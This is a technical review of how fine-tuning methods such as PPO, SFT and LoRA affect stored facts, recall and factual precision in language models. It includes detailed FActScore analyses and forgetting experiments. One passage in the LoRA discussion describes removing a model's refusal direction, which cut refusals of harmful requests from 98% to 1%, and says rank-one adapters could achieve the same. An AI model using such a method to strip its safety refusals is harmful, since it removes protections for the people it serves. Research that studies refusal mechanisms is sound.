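Fine-tuning did greatly change the direction inside the models that governs refusal of harmful requests. It also changes the models' confidence, and Du and colleagues looked for the cause in "entropy neurons", which adjust confidence without changing which token a model ranks first. These neurons were largely the same before and after fine-tuning, so the change in confidence, which could affect how readily a model guesses, remains unexplained.

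### Facts a model stores but doesn't produce

A wrong answer is weak evidence that a model lacks a fact. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct one scores higher. It compares scores based on the model's output probabilities, including the probability of "True" when the model is asked whether an answer is right, with scores from a simple classifier that reads the model's hidden states. It defines hidden knowledge as the extent to which knowledge measured from the hidden states exceeds knowledge measured from the output probabilities.

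The researchers tested three tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions, sampling 1,000 answers to each. The classifier beat the best external score by 40% on average, with gaps ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, it ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced a correct answer. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and never wrote "Volvo Buses", but the classifier ranked "Volvo Buses" first.

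Picking the right answer from a list is easier than producing it, so a faint association might be enough to count as hidden knowledge. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test that also works on models with private weights. The test counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it, and as recalled if the model could answer four questions about it without the passage. Two of the questions reversed the direction of the source text. For example, if the text started from a band, a reversed question asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

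Of 2,150 facts, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95% to 98% but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third without reasoning first. Rare facts were much harder to recall than to store. Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and directly recalled 85% of those. For the least-viewed fifth, it stored 94.5% and directly recalled 63% of those. When allowed to think before answering, models designed for reasoning recalled 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had otherwise missed.

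The passage may help a model infer an answer as well as remember it, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts. Wikipedia also covers relatively prominent subjects. More importantly, neither study compared the same model before and after fine-tuning, so neither shows that fine-tuning caused the failures of recall.

### Reinforcement learning can improve recall

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, did make that comparison. They took two instruction-tuned Qwen3 models and chose questions the models couldn't answer. They trained the models on facts whose subject and answer never appeared together in a large collection of web text, and tested them on facts whose subject and answer often did, so the models had probably seen the test facts in pretraining. The two sets also covered different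 kinds of fact.

GRPO raised accuracy on the test facts from 0% to 10.1% in the smaller model and to 7.1% in the larger. SFT on the same training questions reached less than 1% in both. The models could not have learned the test facts from the training data, so GRPO probably improved their access to facts they already stored. But the estimate of what they had seen in pretraining is only a proxy, and the models still missed about nine in ten test facts.

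Most of the gain came from repeatedly training on fresh answers. When Zhang and colleagues collected the smaller model's correct answers once and trained on those, accuracy reached only 2.4%. When they collected new correct answers from the current model throughout training, it reached 9.6%, nearly as high as with GRPO. PPO also trains on fresh answers, but ordinary RLHF rewards the answers raters prefer, whether or not they are correct.

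Zhang and colleagues also compared hidden states in versions of Qwen2.5-32B and found that fine-tuning had changed the representations of questions more than those of factual statements. They take this to mean that training mainly alters how a model processes questions and leaves the facts alone. But the difference was slight for the instruction-tuned version, whose hidden states had an average similarity to the pretrained model's of 0.966 for questions and 0.976 for statements.

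Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, also found that reinforcement learning with checkable answers can teach models to recall their stored knowledge better. But models can also invent facts while reasoning, and Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that this makes a false final answer more likely.

### What limiting weight changes could prevent

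The three explanations make different predictions about LoRA, or any other method that keeps the weights close to their starting values.

| | Erasure | Failed recall | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answers get worse | Ones the pretrained model got right | Ones the pretrained model got right | Ones it didn't know and left out |
| Do context or reasoning bring the fact back? | No | Often | No, because the model never had it |
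| Would limiting weight changes help? | Probably | It could, but it could also block improvements | Not necessarily |

Removing a LoRA adapter restores the pretrained model exactly, but while the adapter is in place, its correction can cancel the part of the original matrix W that supplied a fact. LoRA should therefore reduce erasure and protect recall only if the correction has little effect on the inputs that bring out stored facts. Tightly limiting the correction might also prevent the kind of gain in recall that Zhang and colleagues found.

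Guessing is harder to prevent with LoRA, because a model can learn a habit with very little change to its weights. Kang and colleagues used LoRA at rank 16 in all their experiments, and their models still learned both to guess and to abstain. SFT had already taught those models to do some of each before PPO, so PPO only had to change when they guessed and when they abstained.

The refusal experiments by Du and colleagues suggest that even rank 16 may be more than a habit needs. To remove a direction r, a vector of length one, from a hidden state h, they subtracted r(rᵀh). Doing this to a matrix's output Wh gives

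Wh − r(rᵀW)h,

which is the same as adding −r(rᵀW) to W. That correction has rank one. Removing the tuned Llama's own refusal direction throughout the network cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%. Rank-one adapters on the matrices that write to the hidden state could have nearly the same effect. A habit of guessing about obscure people may be more complicated, but a low rank alone doesn't rule it out.

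To distinguish these possibilities, an experiment could first sort questions by whether the pretrained model can answer them, as Gekhman and colleagues did, then train one copy of the model with full fine-tuning and another with LoRA. If LoRA did better mainly on questions the pretrained model could answer, it would be preserving stored facts or access to them. If it did better mainly on the other questions, by abstaining more often, it would be limiting guessing. A single FActScore for each model can't separate these cases because it combines both kinds of error.

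## What happened to factuality when PPO was run with LoRA?

PPO with LoRA lowered factual precision much less than PPO with full fine-tuning, although the LoRA models still made more false statements than the SFT model. In the only direct test, which Sun and colleagues ran in 2023, the fully tuned model's FActScore was 5.2 points below the SFT model's, while the most comparable LoRA model's was 0.3 points below. The gap between the two PPO models is probably too large to be due to which biographies they happened to write. It is much less certain that LoRA caused the gap, because Sun and colleagues took the fully tuned model from another project instead of training their own.

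### The AlpacaFarm models

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) released *AlpacaFarm*, a set of data, models and training code for studying preference fine-tuning cheaply. They fine-tuned Llama-7B on 10,000 instructions with example answers to produce an SFT model called SFT10k. They then collected comparisons between pairs of its answers to another 10,000 instructions, trained a reward model on the comparisons, and ran PPO on 20,000 further instructions. They did this once with crowdworkers' comparisons and once with simulated ones from OpenAI models prompted in 13 different ways.

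AlpacaFarm measures success by win rate, the share of 805 test instructions on which a judge prefers the model's answer to one from Davinci003, an OpenAI model. PPO raised the win rate from 37% to 47% in the simulated version and from 44% to 55% in the human version.

The crowdworkers had little opportunity to check facts. Their guidelines listed accuracy as a criterion, along with helpfulness, natural-sounding language and personal preference, but Dubois and colleagues expected each comparison to take no more than a minute and paid 25 cents for it. The crowdworkers preferred the longer answer 62% of the time, and PPO made answers longer. The average length on the test instructions rose from 278 characters to 683 after 40 PPO steps on human preferences.

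Some of the added text was invented. When asked who made Berlin, SFT10k replied that the German people did. The PPO model trained on simulated preferences wrote a full paragraph, in which the "Tubal and Jabal tribes" arrived around 2300 BC and the Romans later renamed the city "Berlinium". Dubois and colleagues noted that hallucinations continued after PPO, and they couldn't tell whether training had improved the model's knowledge.

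### The LoRA runs

Sun and colleagues repeated the PPO stage with adapters of rank k = 8 on the attention matrices, which trained about 0.2% as many parameters as the model contains. They set α to 64, so the scaling factor α/k was 8. A factor this large has roughly the same effect as a higher learning rate, so the training was not especially gentle despite the low rank.

They also varied the KL penalty. The standard version used β = 0.02, the value that Dubois and colleagues had chosen for human preferences. A second version, called clamping, removes the small bonus for negative log ratios by setting them to zero. A third uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares both models with the midpoint between them:

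JS = ½ KL(π ‖ m) + ½ KL(π_ref ‖ m), where m = ½(π + π_ref).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, while the KL divergence has no upper limit. The Jensen-Shannon penalty is therefore smaller for very large departures from the reference model. In the last version, Sun and colleagues removed the penalty.

| PPO model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm's released model, full fine-tuning | 46.7% |
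| LoRA, standard KL penalty | 46.7% |
| LoRA, clamped KL penalty | 47.5% |
| LoRA, Jensen-Shannon penalty | 49.8% |
| LoRA, no penalty | 48.2% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty is unnecessary with LoRA and that Jensen-Shannon is a promising alternative. The ranking is less certain than that suggests. Dubois and colleagues put the standard error of such a win rate at 1.7 to 1.8 points, so the difference between two independent win rates has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and the largest gap in the table is only 3.1. Jensen-Shannon did stay ahead at every checkpoint after step 60, but the checkpoints came from continuous training and were tested on the same instructions, so they aren't independent confirmations.

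The LoRA model's win rate was about the same as the fully tuned model's, and about ten points above the one Dubois and colleagues reported for SFT10k. This rules out the explanation that LoRA preserved factuality only because it failed to learn from the reward model and so left SFT10k much as it was.

The LoRA policies also moved a long way from the reference model. Sun and colleagues measured the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary on 28,000 tokens of AlpacaFarm text, and it kept growing in every run. At step 180, it was six times as large without the KL penalty as with the standard one. Win rates were highest when the divergence was between 0.05 and 0.12 per token, and fell above that range. Reward rose in proportion to the square root of the divergence until the divergence reached about 0.16 per token. To test larger divergences, they ran a version that rewarded divergence instead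 of penalising it, and the reward levelled off or started to fall.

### Precision and the number of false statements

To measure factuality, Sun and colleagues asked each model for biographies of the 183 people in the original FActScore test. ChatGPT checked the atomic facts against Wikipedia passages. The last two columns of the table are estimates, calculated by multiplying the FActScore by the average number of facts.

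| Model | FActScore | Tokens per biography | Facts per biography | True facts | False facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT10k | 39.7% | 121 | 19.3 | 7.7 | 11.6 |
| PPO, full fine-tuning | 34.5% | 248 | 37.1 | 12.8 | 24.3 |
| PPO with LoRA, KL penalty | 39.4% | 171 | 26.7 | 10.5 | 16.2 |
| PPO with LoRA, Jensen-Shannon | 38.2% | 199 | 30.7 | 11.7 | 19.0 |
| PPO with LoRA, no penalty | 38.4% | 218 | 33.9 | 13.0 | 20.9 |

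"False" here means that the checker found no support for the fact. Multiplying the averages is also inexact, because FActScore weights every biography equally, regardless of length. The exact count of true facts is the product plus the covariance between a biography's precision and its number of facts. If precision had a standard deviation of 20 points across biographies, the number of facts had a standard deviation of 10, and the correlation between them was 0.3, the estimate would be off by 0.2 × 10 × 0.3 = 0.6 facts, which is small compared with most of the differences in the table.

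SFT10k's score is believable. Alpaca 7B, which has the same base model and was trained on more of the same data, scored about 40% and averaged 17.4 facts per answer when Min and colleagues tested it on 500 other people. It answered every request, so refusals probably had little effect on SFT10k's score either.

The LoRA study's abstract says LoRA "largely mitigates" PPO's effect on factuality, but the caption of its factuality table says "somewhat mitigates". Each phrase fairly describes a different quantity. Full fine-tuning lowered precision by 5.2 points and added about 12.7 false facts to the average biography. The next table shows how much of each change LoRA avoided.

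| LoRA run | Share of the precision loss avoided | Share of the added false facts avoided |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 94% | 64% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 71% | 42% |
| No penalty | 75% | 27% |

LoRA largely limited the damage to factuality if the measure is the chance that any one statement is wrong, but only somewhat if it is the number of errors a reader would have to correct. Without the penalty, there were 80% more errors to correct than with SFT10k.

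LoRA without a penalty gave about as many true facts as full PPO and over three fewer false ones, so it did better on precision and on any measure that also counts completeness. Whether PPO improved on SFT10k depends on the measure. On a rough F1@K at K = 20, calculated from the averages, even full PPO made the model better at writing biographies. SFT10k scored 0.39, full PPO and LoRA with the KL penalty both scored 0.45, and LoRA without a penalty scored 0.48.

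### How much does length explain?

Longer biographies tend to be less precise even when training hasn't changed the model. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of the same 183 people at different lengths. Precision was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether early mistakes lead to later ones. They made each biography's opening sentence false, for example by changing a date of birth, and let the model continue. Precision in the later sentences was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% after the original opening. But precision fell more when the model kept writing about one topic than when it covered several. They conclude that a model starts with facts it has learned well and, when those run out, goes on to details in which it has less confidence.

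Full PPO doubled the length of the biographies, so some of its 5.2-point loss should come from length. GPT-4o lost 2.3 points when its biographies went from 100 to 200 words, but Llama-7B is much weaker and presumably runs out of reliable facts sooner. The LoRA runs are a better guide because they start from the same base model and vary in length. A straight line fitted to SFT10k and the three LoRA models falls by about 0.1 points per additional fact. At full PPO's 37.1 facts, the line predicts a score of 37.9%, but full PPO scored 34.5%. Length would then account for about 1.8 points of the loss and leave 3.4 unexplained.

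A line through four points is crude, and using it this way assumes that the LoRA models lost precision only because they wrote more. But the most important comparison doesn't depend on the line. LoRA without a penalty wrote 91% as many facts as full PPO and scored 3.9 points higher.

Full PPO added about 18 facts per biography relative to SFT10k, and on balance 29% of them were true. For the LoRA runs, 36% to 39% were true, nearly matching SFT10k's own precision. The fully tuned model might have added less accurate details, or it might have become less accurate about details that SFT10k would have included anyway. Scoring only the first 19 facts in each biography would help to separate these explanations.

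One published example shows the second kind of error. Don Featherstone, who designed the plastic pink flamingo, was born in Massachusetts and died in 2015. SFT10k gave the right year of death but the wrong birthplace. The fully tuned model, LoRA with the KL penalty and LoRA without a penalty all gave 1991 as the year of death. The first two also gave Los Angeles as his birthplace, while LoRA without a penalty gave Massachusetts. Both LoRA models correctly connected him with the company Union Products, which the other two models didn't mention. The example has only one sampled answer from each model, so the wrong year could be a coincidence, but LoRA didn't guarantee that a fact SFT10k got right would stay right.

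*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023) reports that PPO with an ordinary reward model also taught a model that describes images to write longer responses instead of more accurate ones. As a result, the model improved on a general benchmark but did poorly on a hallucination benchmark.

### Did LoRA keep the model close to the original?

Sun and colleagues argue that LoRA acts as a regulariser because its frozen weights already discourage large changes to the model, so a separate penalty adds little. This would explain why removing the penalty did not hurt the win rate and lowered FActScore only from 39.4% to 38.4%.

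The measurements of drift don't fit this account easily. Without the penalty, the LoRA policy's outputs moved up to six times as far from the reference, but its factual precision hardly changed. So either LoRA wasn't protecting factuality by keeping outputs close to the original, or the closeness that matters is something the average KL divergence doesn't measure. The second possibility is quite plausible, because a model that changes its tone, adds lists and writes longer sentences has a large KL divergence even if it gives the same birth dates as before.

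Two details weaken the inference. The divergence was measured on answers to AlpacaFarm's varied instructions, and the policy may have changed less, or differently, on requests for biographies. The sixfold ratio was measured at step 180. It was probably smaller at step 100, where Sun and colleagues compared the win rates of their penalties.

Sun and colleagues trained a fully fine-tuned model with a penalty and LoRA models with and without one. Testing the regulariser idea properly also requires a fully fine-tuned model without a penalty. If removing the penalty lowered a fully tuned model's FActScore by far more than one point, LoRA would indeed seem to be regularising the model in place of the penalty. If the drop were also about one point, the penalty would have little effect on factuality in this setting, whichever weights are trained. Sun and colleagues call the missing run a major caveat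 and explain that they couldn't afford it.

Unlike full fine-tuning, the adapters also had a low rank and changed only the attention matrices. Either restriction could have caused the higher score.

### How large is the margin of error?

Sun and colleagues give no error bars for FActScore, but one can estimate them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating the test questions as a random sample from a larger set of possible questions. The standard error of an average score is then the standard deviation of the individual scores divided by the square root of their number. Here, each individual score must be for a whole biography, because facts about the same person tend to be right or wrong together, and counting them as independent would make the result look too precise. For this reason, *It's All Training* (2026), which reports FActScores for 500 subjects, computes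 its intervals by resampling whole subjects.

We have to assume a standard deviation between biographies. If it is 20 points for each model, the standard error of one FActScore is 20/√183, or about 1.5 points. The standard error can't be much above 3.6 points, even if every biography is either entirely true or entirely false.

For a comparison, what matters is the difference on the same people. If two models both do well on famous people and badly on obscure ones, much of the variation cancels out. Miller gives the formula

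SE(A − B) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B ),

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores. With r = 0.5, another assumption, the standard error of a difference is again about 1.5, and the 95% interval extends 2.9 points each way.

| Comparison | Difference in FActScore | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SFT10k over full PPO | 5.2 | 2.3 to 8.1 |
| LoRA with KL penalty over full PPO | 4.9 | 2.0 to 7.8 |
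| LoRA without penalty over full PPO | 3.9 | 1.0 to 6.8 |
| SFT10k over LoRA with KL penalty | 0.3 | −2.6 to 3.2 |
| SFT10k over LoRA without penalty | 1.3 | −1.6 to 4.2 |

Under these assumptions, full PPO really was less precise than the other models on biographies of this kind. LoRA appeared to lose almost no precision, but this is much less certain, because the true loss with the KL penalty could be zero or three points. With less favourable assumptions (a standard deviation of 25 and a correlation of 0.3), the intervals extend 4.3 points each way. LoRA with the KL penalty would still be more precise than full PPO, but LoRA without the penalty might not be.

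These intervals cover only the uncertainty from the choice of people. They don't measure how much retraining each model with a different random seed would change the scores. Reinforcement learning runs can differ noticeably, and the evidence on full fine-tuning comes from a single checkpoint.

### Differences other than LoRA

That checkpoint is the weakest part of the comparison. Dubois and colleagues trained it with their own settings and chose when to stop by win rate, which peaked after 40 to 80 PPO steps. Sun and colleagues compared their LoRA penalties at step 100. Matching the number of steps wouldn't have made the comparison fair, because a step of PPO with LoRA may not change the model as much as a step with full fine-tuning. But the stopping point affects how much the models write. In the AlpacaFarm runs on human preferences, the average answer fell from 683 characters at step 40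 to 624 at step 80 and 496 at step 200. A later checkpoint from the same full fine-tuning run might therefore have written shorter biographies with fewer errors. It might also have been worse, since the win rate had started to fall by then.

A fairer design would start both methods from the same SFT model with the same reward model, tune the learning rate for each, and compare checkpoints with the same reward or length. Sun and colleagues did match the win rates closely, which helps, though this was partly luck.

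FActScore could have exaggerated the gap. Zhao and colleagues had people check 786 facts from biographies against the whole internet, and FActScore matched the majority label on only 70% of them, mainly because true details were missing from the person's Wikipedia page. Full PPO may have added more such details.

ChatGPT's tendency to accept false facts raises scores instead. Min and colleagues found that it overrated InstructGPT's biographies by 5.1 points. AlpacaFarm's SFT data came from a similar OpenAI model, so all five scores in the LoRA study could be several points too high. The ranking wouldn't change if ChatGPT overrated every model equally, but nobody has checked a sample of these biographies by hand.

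Even a perfect comparison of these models would have covered only one 7-billion-parameter model from early 2023 and one kind of request. LoRA might make less difference on questions where the model knows more, because there is less precision to lose.

### Later work has not repeated the test

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the factuality result. The study's other findings have more support. In their 2026 survey, Li and colleagues cite LoRA-based PPO on Llama-7B as evidence that LoRA can match or slightly outperform full fine-tuning with far less memory. They also cite a later report of comparable results in reinforcement learning at very low ranks. They don't mention factuality there.

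The closest later comparisons use other training methods and measure other things:

- *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned reasoning models to refuse harmful requests. Full fine-tuning lowered their accuracy in mathematics, science and programming, while LoRA made them about as safe and largely avoided that loss. The pattern held for three model sizes and two architectures.
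- *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) also found advantages for LoRA in safety training, in comparisons that included DPO.
- Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, found the reverse with a model the size of GPT-2. Full fine-tuning consistently did better than LoRA at detecting paraphrases and continuing Shakespeare's sonnets.
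- *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) applied DPO to Qwen3.5-4B with rank-8 adapters on the attention matrices of only 8 of its 32 layers, which trained 0.034% of the parameters. The model still lost ability on some tasks.

The two safety studies make it more plausible that LoRA reduces the side effects of fine-tuning in general. They don't show that it reduces the loss of factuality, because a model can keep its ability to solve equations and still fill a biography with invented details. Feng and Yang's result suggests that a model trained with LoRA may also learn less of what the training is meant to teach.

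Repeating the original test would not be difficult today. Sun and colleagues released their LoRA weights on Hugging Face (*A LoRA-based implementation of AlpacaFarm RLHF PPO*), and AlpacaFarm's models and code are also public. Anyone could generate the biographies again, score them with a newer checker and calculate real error bars. Finding out whether LoRA caused the difference would require training new models with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, each with and without the KL penalty, using several random seeds for each of the four combinations.

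## Does LoRA preserve knowledge better than full fine-tuning?

LoRA usually preserves a model's general skills better than full fine-tuning does, but it protects stored facts only modestly. The evidence comes from supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce text it is given, and most of it is from tests of reasoning and common sense. A model can pass those tests and still get an actor's birthplace wrong, so the few studies that tested facts directly matter more here.

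### General skills after training on code and mathematics

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on programming or mathematics, using either full fine-tuning or LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. They applied LoRA to all the large matrices in each block and searched for the best learning rate for each method. To measure forgetting, they averaged the model's accuracy on three multiple-choice tests: HellaSwag (choose the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene), WinoGrande (work out what a pronoun refers to) and ARC-Challenge (school science). Guessing would average about 33%. Only the science questions draw much on facts, so the average mainly measures general skills.

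They used two kinds of training data: questions with answers, and billions of tokens of plain text. The table gives each method's best score on the new skill and its general-skills average after training. LoRA has rank 256 except where marked.

| Training data | New skill, full | New skill, LoRA | General skills, full | General skills, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, questions and answers | 49.7% | 49.8% | 41.4% | 50.9% (rank 64) |
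| Programming, plain text | 26.3% | 22.4% | 54.5% | 61.7% |
| Mathematics, questions and answers | 64.2% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 56.7% |
| Mathematics, plain text | 29.3% | 20.3% | 61.3% | 61.6% |

LoRA preserved much more of the model's general skills than full fine-tuning did after training on programming, but hardly any more after training on mathematics. Models trained at lower ranks forgot less but also learned less. After four passes through the programming questions, the rank-64 model solved 41.7% of the test problems and the rank-16 model solved 35.8%, so part of LoRA's advantage in the first row probably came from learning less of the new skill.

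A model that changes little during fine-tuning also forgets little, so the useful comparison is between models that have learned equally well. LoRA at rank 256 performed as well as full fine-tuning on the programming questions and forgot less, but full fine-tuning had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting on the mathematics questions. Because the results are mixed, Biderman and colleagues find it hard to conclude that the two methods differ fundamentally.

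They also tried two standard ways of restraining full fine-tuning on the programming questions: weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. With either one, the model learned and forgot about as much as it did with ordinary full fine-tuning. With LoRA at rank 256, it learned as much and forgot much less.

LoRA's advantage may depend on how much the new task differs from what the model already does. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found that LoRA and full fine-tuning caused about the same amount of forgetting when models learned to translate, a general skill. It explains that the models could already translate well, so the training required a smaller change than learning code would. Biderman and colleagues similarly suggest that mathematics problems in English are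 closer to the pretraining text than code is. If these explanations are right, LoRA may have little forgetting to prevent in preference fine-tuning, which mostly changes how a model writes ordinary English.

### How LoRA can forget more

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth et al. (2024) tested whether LoRA forgets less only because it learns less. They trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on six text-classification tasks. LoRA and full fine-tuning reached equal accuracy, but LoRA did less damage to the model's ability to predict pretraining text. This measures general language skill and doesn't test particular facts.

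The advantage disappeared at high learning rates. On one of the tasks, rank-8 LoRA with a large learning rate forgot more than full fine-tuning, and accuracy on the task itself didn't reveal the problem. Shuttleworth and colleagues traced the damage to what they call intruder dimensions. One can write any weight matrix as a sum,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

in which each term takes the part of the input that lies along v, multiplies it by σ and sends the result out along u. These vectors are the matrix's singular vectors, and the terms with the largest σ have the greatest effect. Full fine-tuning adjusted the largest terms slightly. LoRA often added a new large term that pointed in a direction unlike any in the original matrix. Formally, a singular vector y of the tuned matrix is an intruder if

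cos(y, xᵢ) < ε for every singular vector xᵢ of the original matrix,

where ε is a chosen threshold. A low-rank correction has to concentrate its whole effect in a few directions, which probably helps to create intruders. In the mathematics models they had disappeared by rank 2,048.

Across learning rates and training times, RoBERTa models with more intruder dimensions forgot more, with a Spearman correlation of 0.97. To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the largest one in each matrix after training. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics with rank-256 LoRA, reducing that intruder's singular value to 0.3 times its original size reversed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. Shrinking original directions of similar size made forgetting worse. This is good evidence that intruders cause some of the damage and that they can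 be made smaller with little loss of the new skill.

Intruder dimensions also accumulate when a model is trained on successive tasks. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each LoRA adapter into the weights before starting the next task. The LoRA models lost earlier skills faster than the fully fine-tuned models did, and models with the lowest-rank adapters lost them fastest.

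*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (Pandey, 2026) reports the opposite for BERT, a similar small model, trained on four tasks in a row. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA, but the LoRA models finished with lower average accuracy, 59.5% against 64.5%. These figures imply that full fine-tuning averaged about 79% on each task just after learning it and LoRA only about 60%, so LoRA had much less to forget. Pandey used the same learning rate for both methods, but Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA needs one about ten times higher, so the LoRA models were probably undertrained.

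### Stored facts after learning new ones

Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss of facts directly, building on an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues in which learning unknown facts made a model forget known ones. They first identified short factual questions that Qwen2.5-1.5B could reliably answer. They then trained it on 8,000 questions it could answer and 8,000 it couldn't, and held out other questions it could answer to test for forgetting.

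During the first pass or two over the training data, the model learned the format, and accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. As the model then memorised the unknown facts, that accuracy fell to 78.0%. When Kaplan and colleagues left out the unknown facts, accuracy ended at 95.8%. The loss therefore came from learning new facts rather than from learning to answer questions.

They then compared several ways of restraining the training. For methods with an adjustable strength or rank, the table shows the best setting they found, plus LoRA at rank 16 for comparison.

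| Training | New facts learned | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT, all weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Weight decay | 90.9% | 80.4% |
| Penalty on distance from earlier weights | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | about 95% | 81.4% |
| Penalty scaled by each weight's importance | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention matrices only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
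| Feed-forward matrices only | 94.1% | 78.2% |

The best LoRA run preserved 5.4 of the 15 points that standard SFT lost, or about a third. The higher rank preserved two points more than the lower one while learning about as many new facts, which is the reverse of what Biderman and colleagues found for general skills. The gap is small, but it is a reason not to assume that a lower rank is safer.

Self-distillation did much better. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model for one pass on known facts, froze a copy as the "teacher", and then continued on the full dataset with the loss

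L = L_task + λ KL(teacher ‖ student).

The first term rewards the model for reproducing the training answers. The second penalizes it for moving its token probabilities away from the teacher's. This resembles the KL penalty in RLHF, except that the text comes from the dataset instead of the model's own answers, and the divergence is computed in the opposite direction. In a follow-up with invented facts, a penalty on only the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position worked as well as one on the whole vocabulary, while a penalty on 76 random tokens had no effect on forgetting. The penalty therefore needs to protect the model's ranking of plausible answers.

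Training only the attention matrices preserved the most facts, but the model learned almost none of the new ones. It still learned the task, answering 94.6% of the known training questions. Kaplan and colleagues then tried training smaller groups of weights, and again found that freezing the rest protected old facts to the extent that it stopped the model from learning new ones. For example, training two of Qwen's three feed-forward matrices taught the model 24.2% of the new facts and left held-out accuracy at 88.3%.

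The attention result may not apply to Sun and colleagues' model, even though they put their adapters on attention alone. In an appendix, Kaplan and colleagues report that training the whole attention block did not prevent forgetting in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the size Sun and colleagues used. Only training a single attention matrix, such as the key or the output matrix, prevented it. The low rank of Sun and colleagues' adapters may also have limited how many facts the attention block could take in, but Kaplan and colleagues didn't test low-rank adapters on attention alone, because they applied LoRA to all modules.

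In the larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, standard SFT also lowered scores more on facts the model had got right only some of the time (18 to 19 points) than on facts it had reliably got right (11 to 12 points). A biography of a minor actor probably depends heavily on facts that a model recalls inconsistently.

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, report a less favourable result for LoRA, with forgetting similar to that of full fine-tuning. They trained models on multiple-choice questions the models had got wrong and counted how many previously correct answers became wrong. The questions covered medicine, science, general knowledge and common sense, so the test measures both factual knowledge and skills. With full fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B learned 127 MMLU questions and forgot 193.

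Yang and colleagues' own method freezes the weights whose updates would raise the loss on questions the model already answers correctly, and trains the rest. It typically freezes half to three-quarters of all weights. With this method, the same model learned 189 questions and forgot none. The test favored the method, because the researchers measured forgetting on the same questions they had used to choose which weights to freeze. Still, the method trains far more weights than LoRA does, so the number of trained weights seems to matter much less than whether the changes conflict with what the model already knows.

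### Why similar names cause forgetting

New facts could displace old ones for at least three reasons. The model might run out of capacity, it might learn a general habit of giving answers it has no basis for, or the new facts might interfere with similar facts it already stores. Kaplan and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by teaching Qwen2.5-1.5B which country each of many invented places was in.

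Some of the invented places had names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both sets used the same form of question, the same real countries as answers and the same number of facts, and the model learned all the invented facts in both cases. However, a million name-like places cut accuracy on real, held-out places by 39 points, while a million random identifiers cut it by about 4. If the model were running out of room or learning to guess, both sets should have done similar damage.

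Kaplan and colleagues also made intermediate names by replacing one or two tokens in a name-like place name with random tokens. They measured how similar the model's internal representation of each kind of name was to its representations of real cities, then taught the model 10,000 facts for each kind.

| Invented place | Similarity to real cities | Loss on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
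| Name with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The intermediate cases make the result more convincing. Without them, the prefix "Loc_" might explain the result by letting the model keep the invented places apart from real ones. Still, the experiment covers only one type of fact, and the invented places are far more uniform than ordinary training data.

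A simple model of memory shows why overlap would have this effect. Represent each subject by a vector k, its key, and each answer by a vector u. The memory is a matrix that adds up one term for every stored fact:

W = Σ u_answer k_subjectᵀ.

To answer a question about a subject, the model multiplies W by the subject's key and picks the answer whose vector matches the result best. A training step on one new fact adds

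ΔW = η (u_new − ū) k_newᵀ,

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average answer vector under the model's current predictions. For an old subject with key k_old, the score of any answer y then changes by

η ⟨u_y, u_new − ū⟩ × ⟨k_new, k_old⟩.

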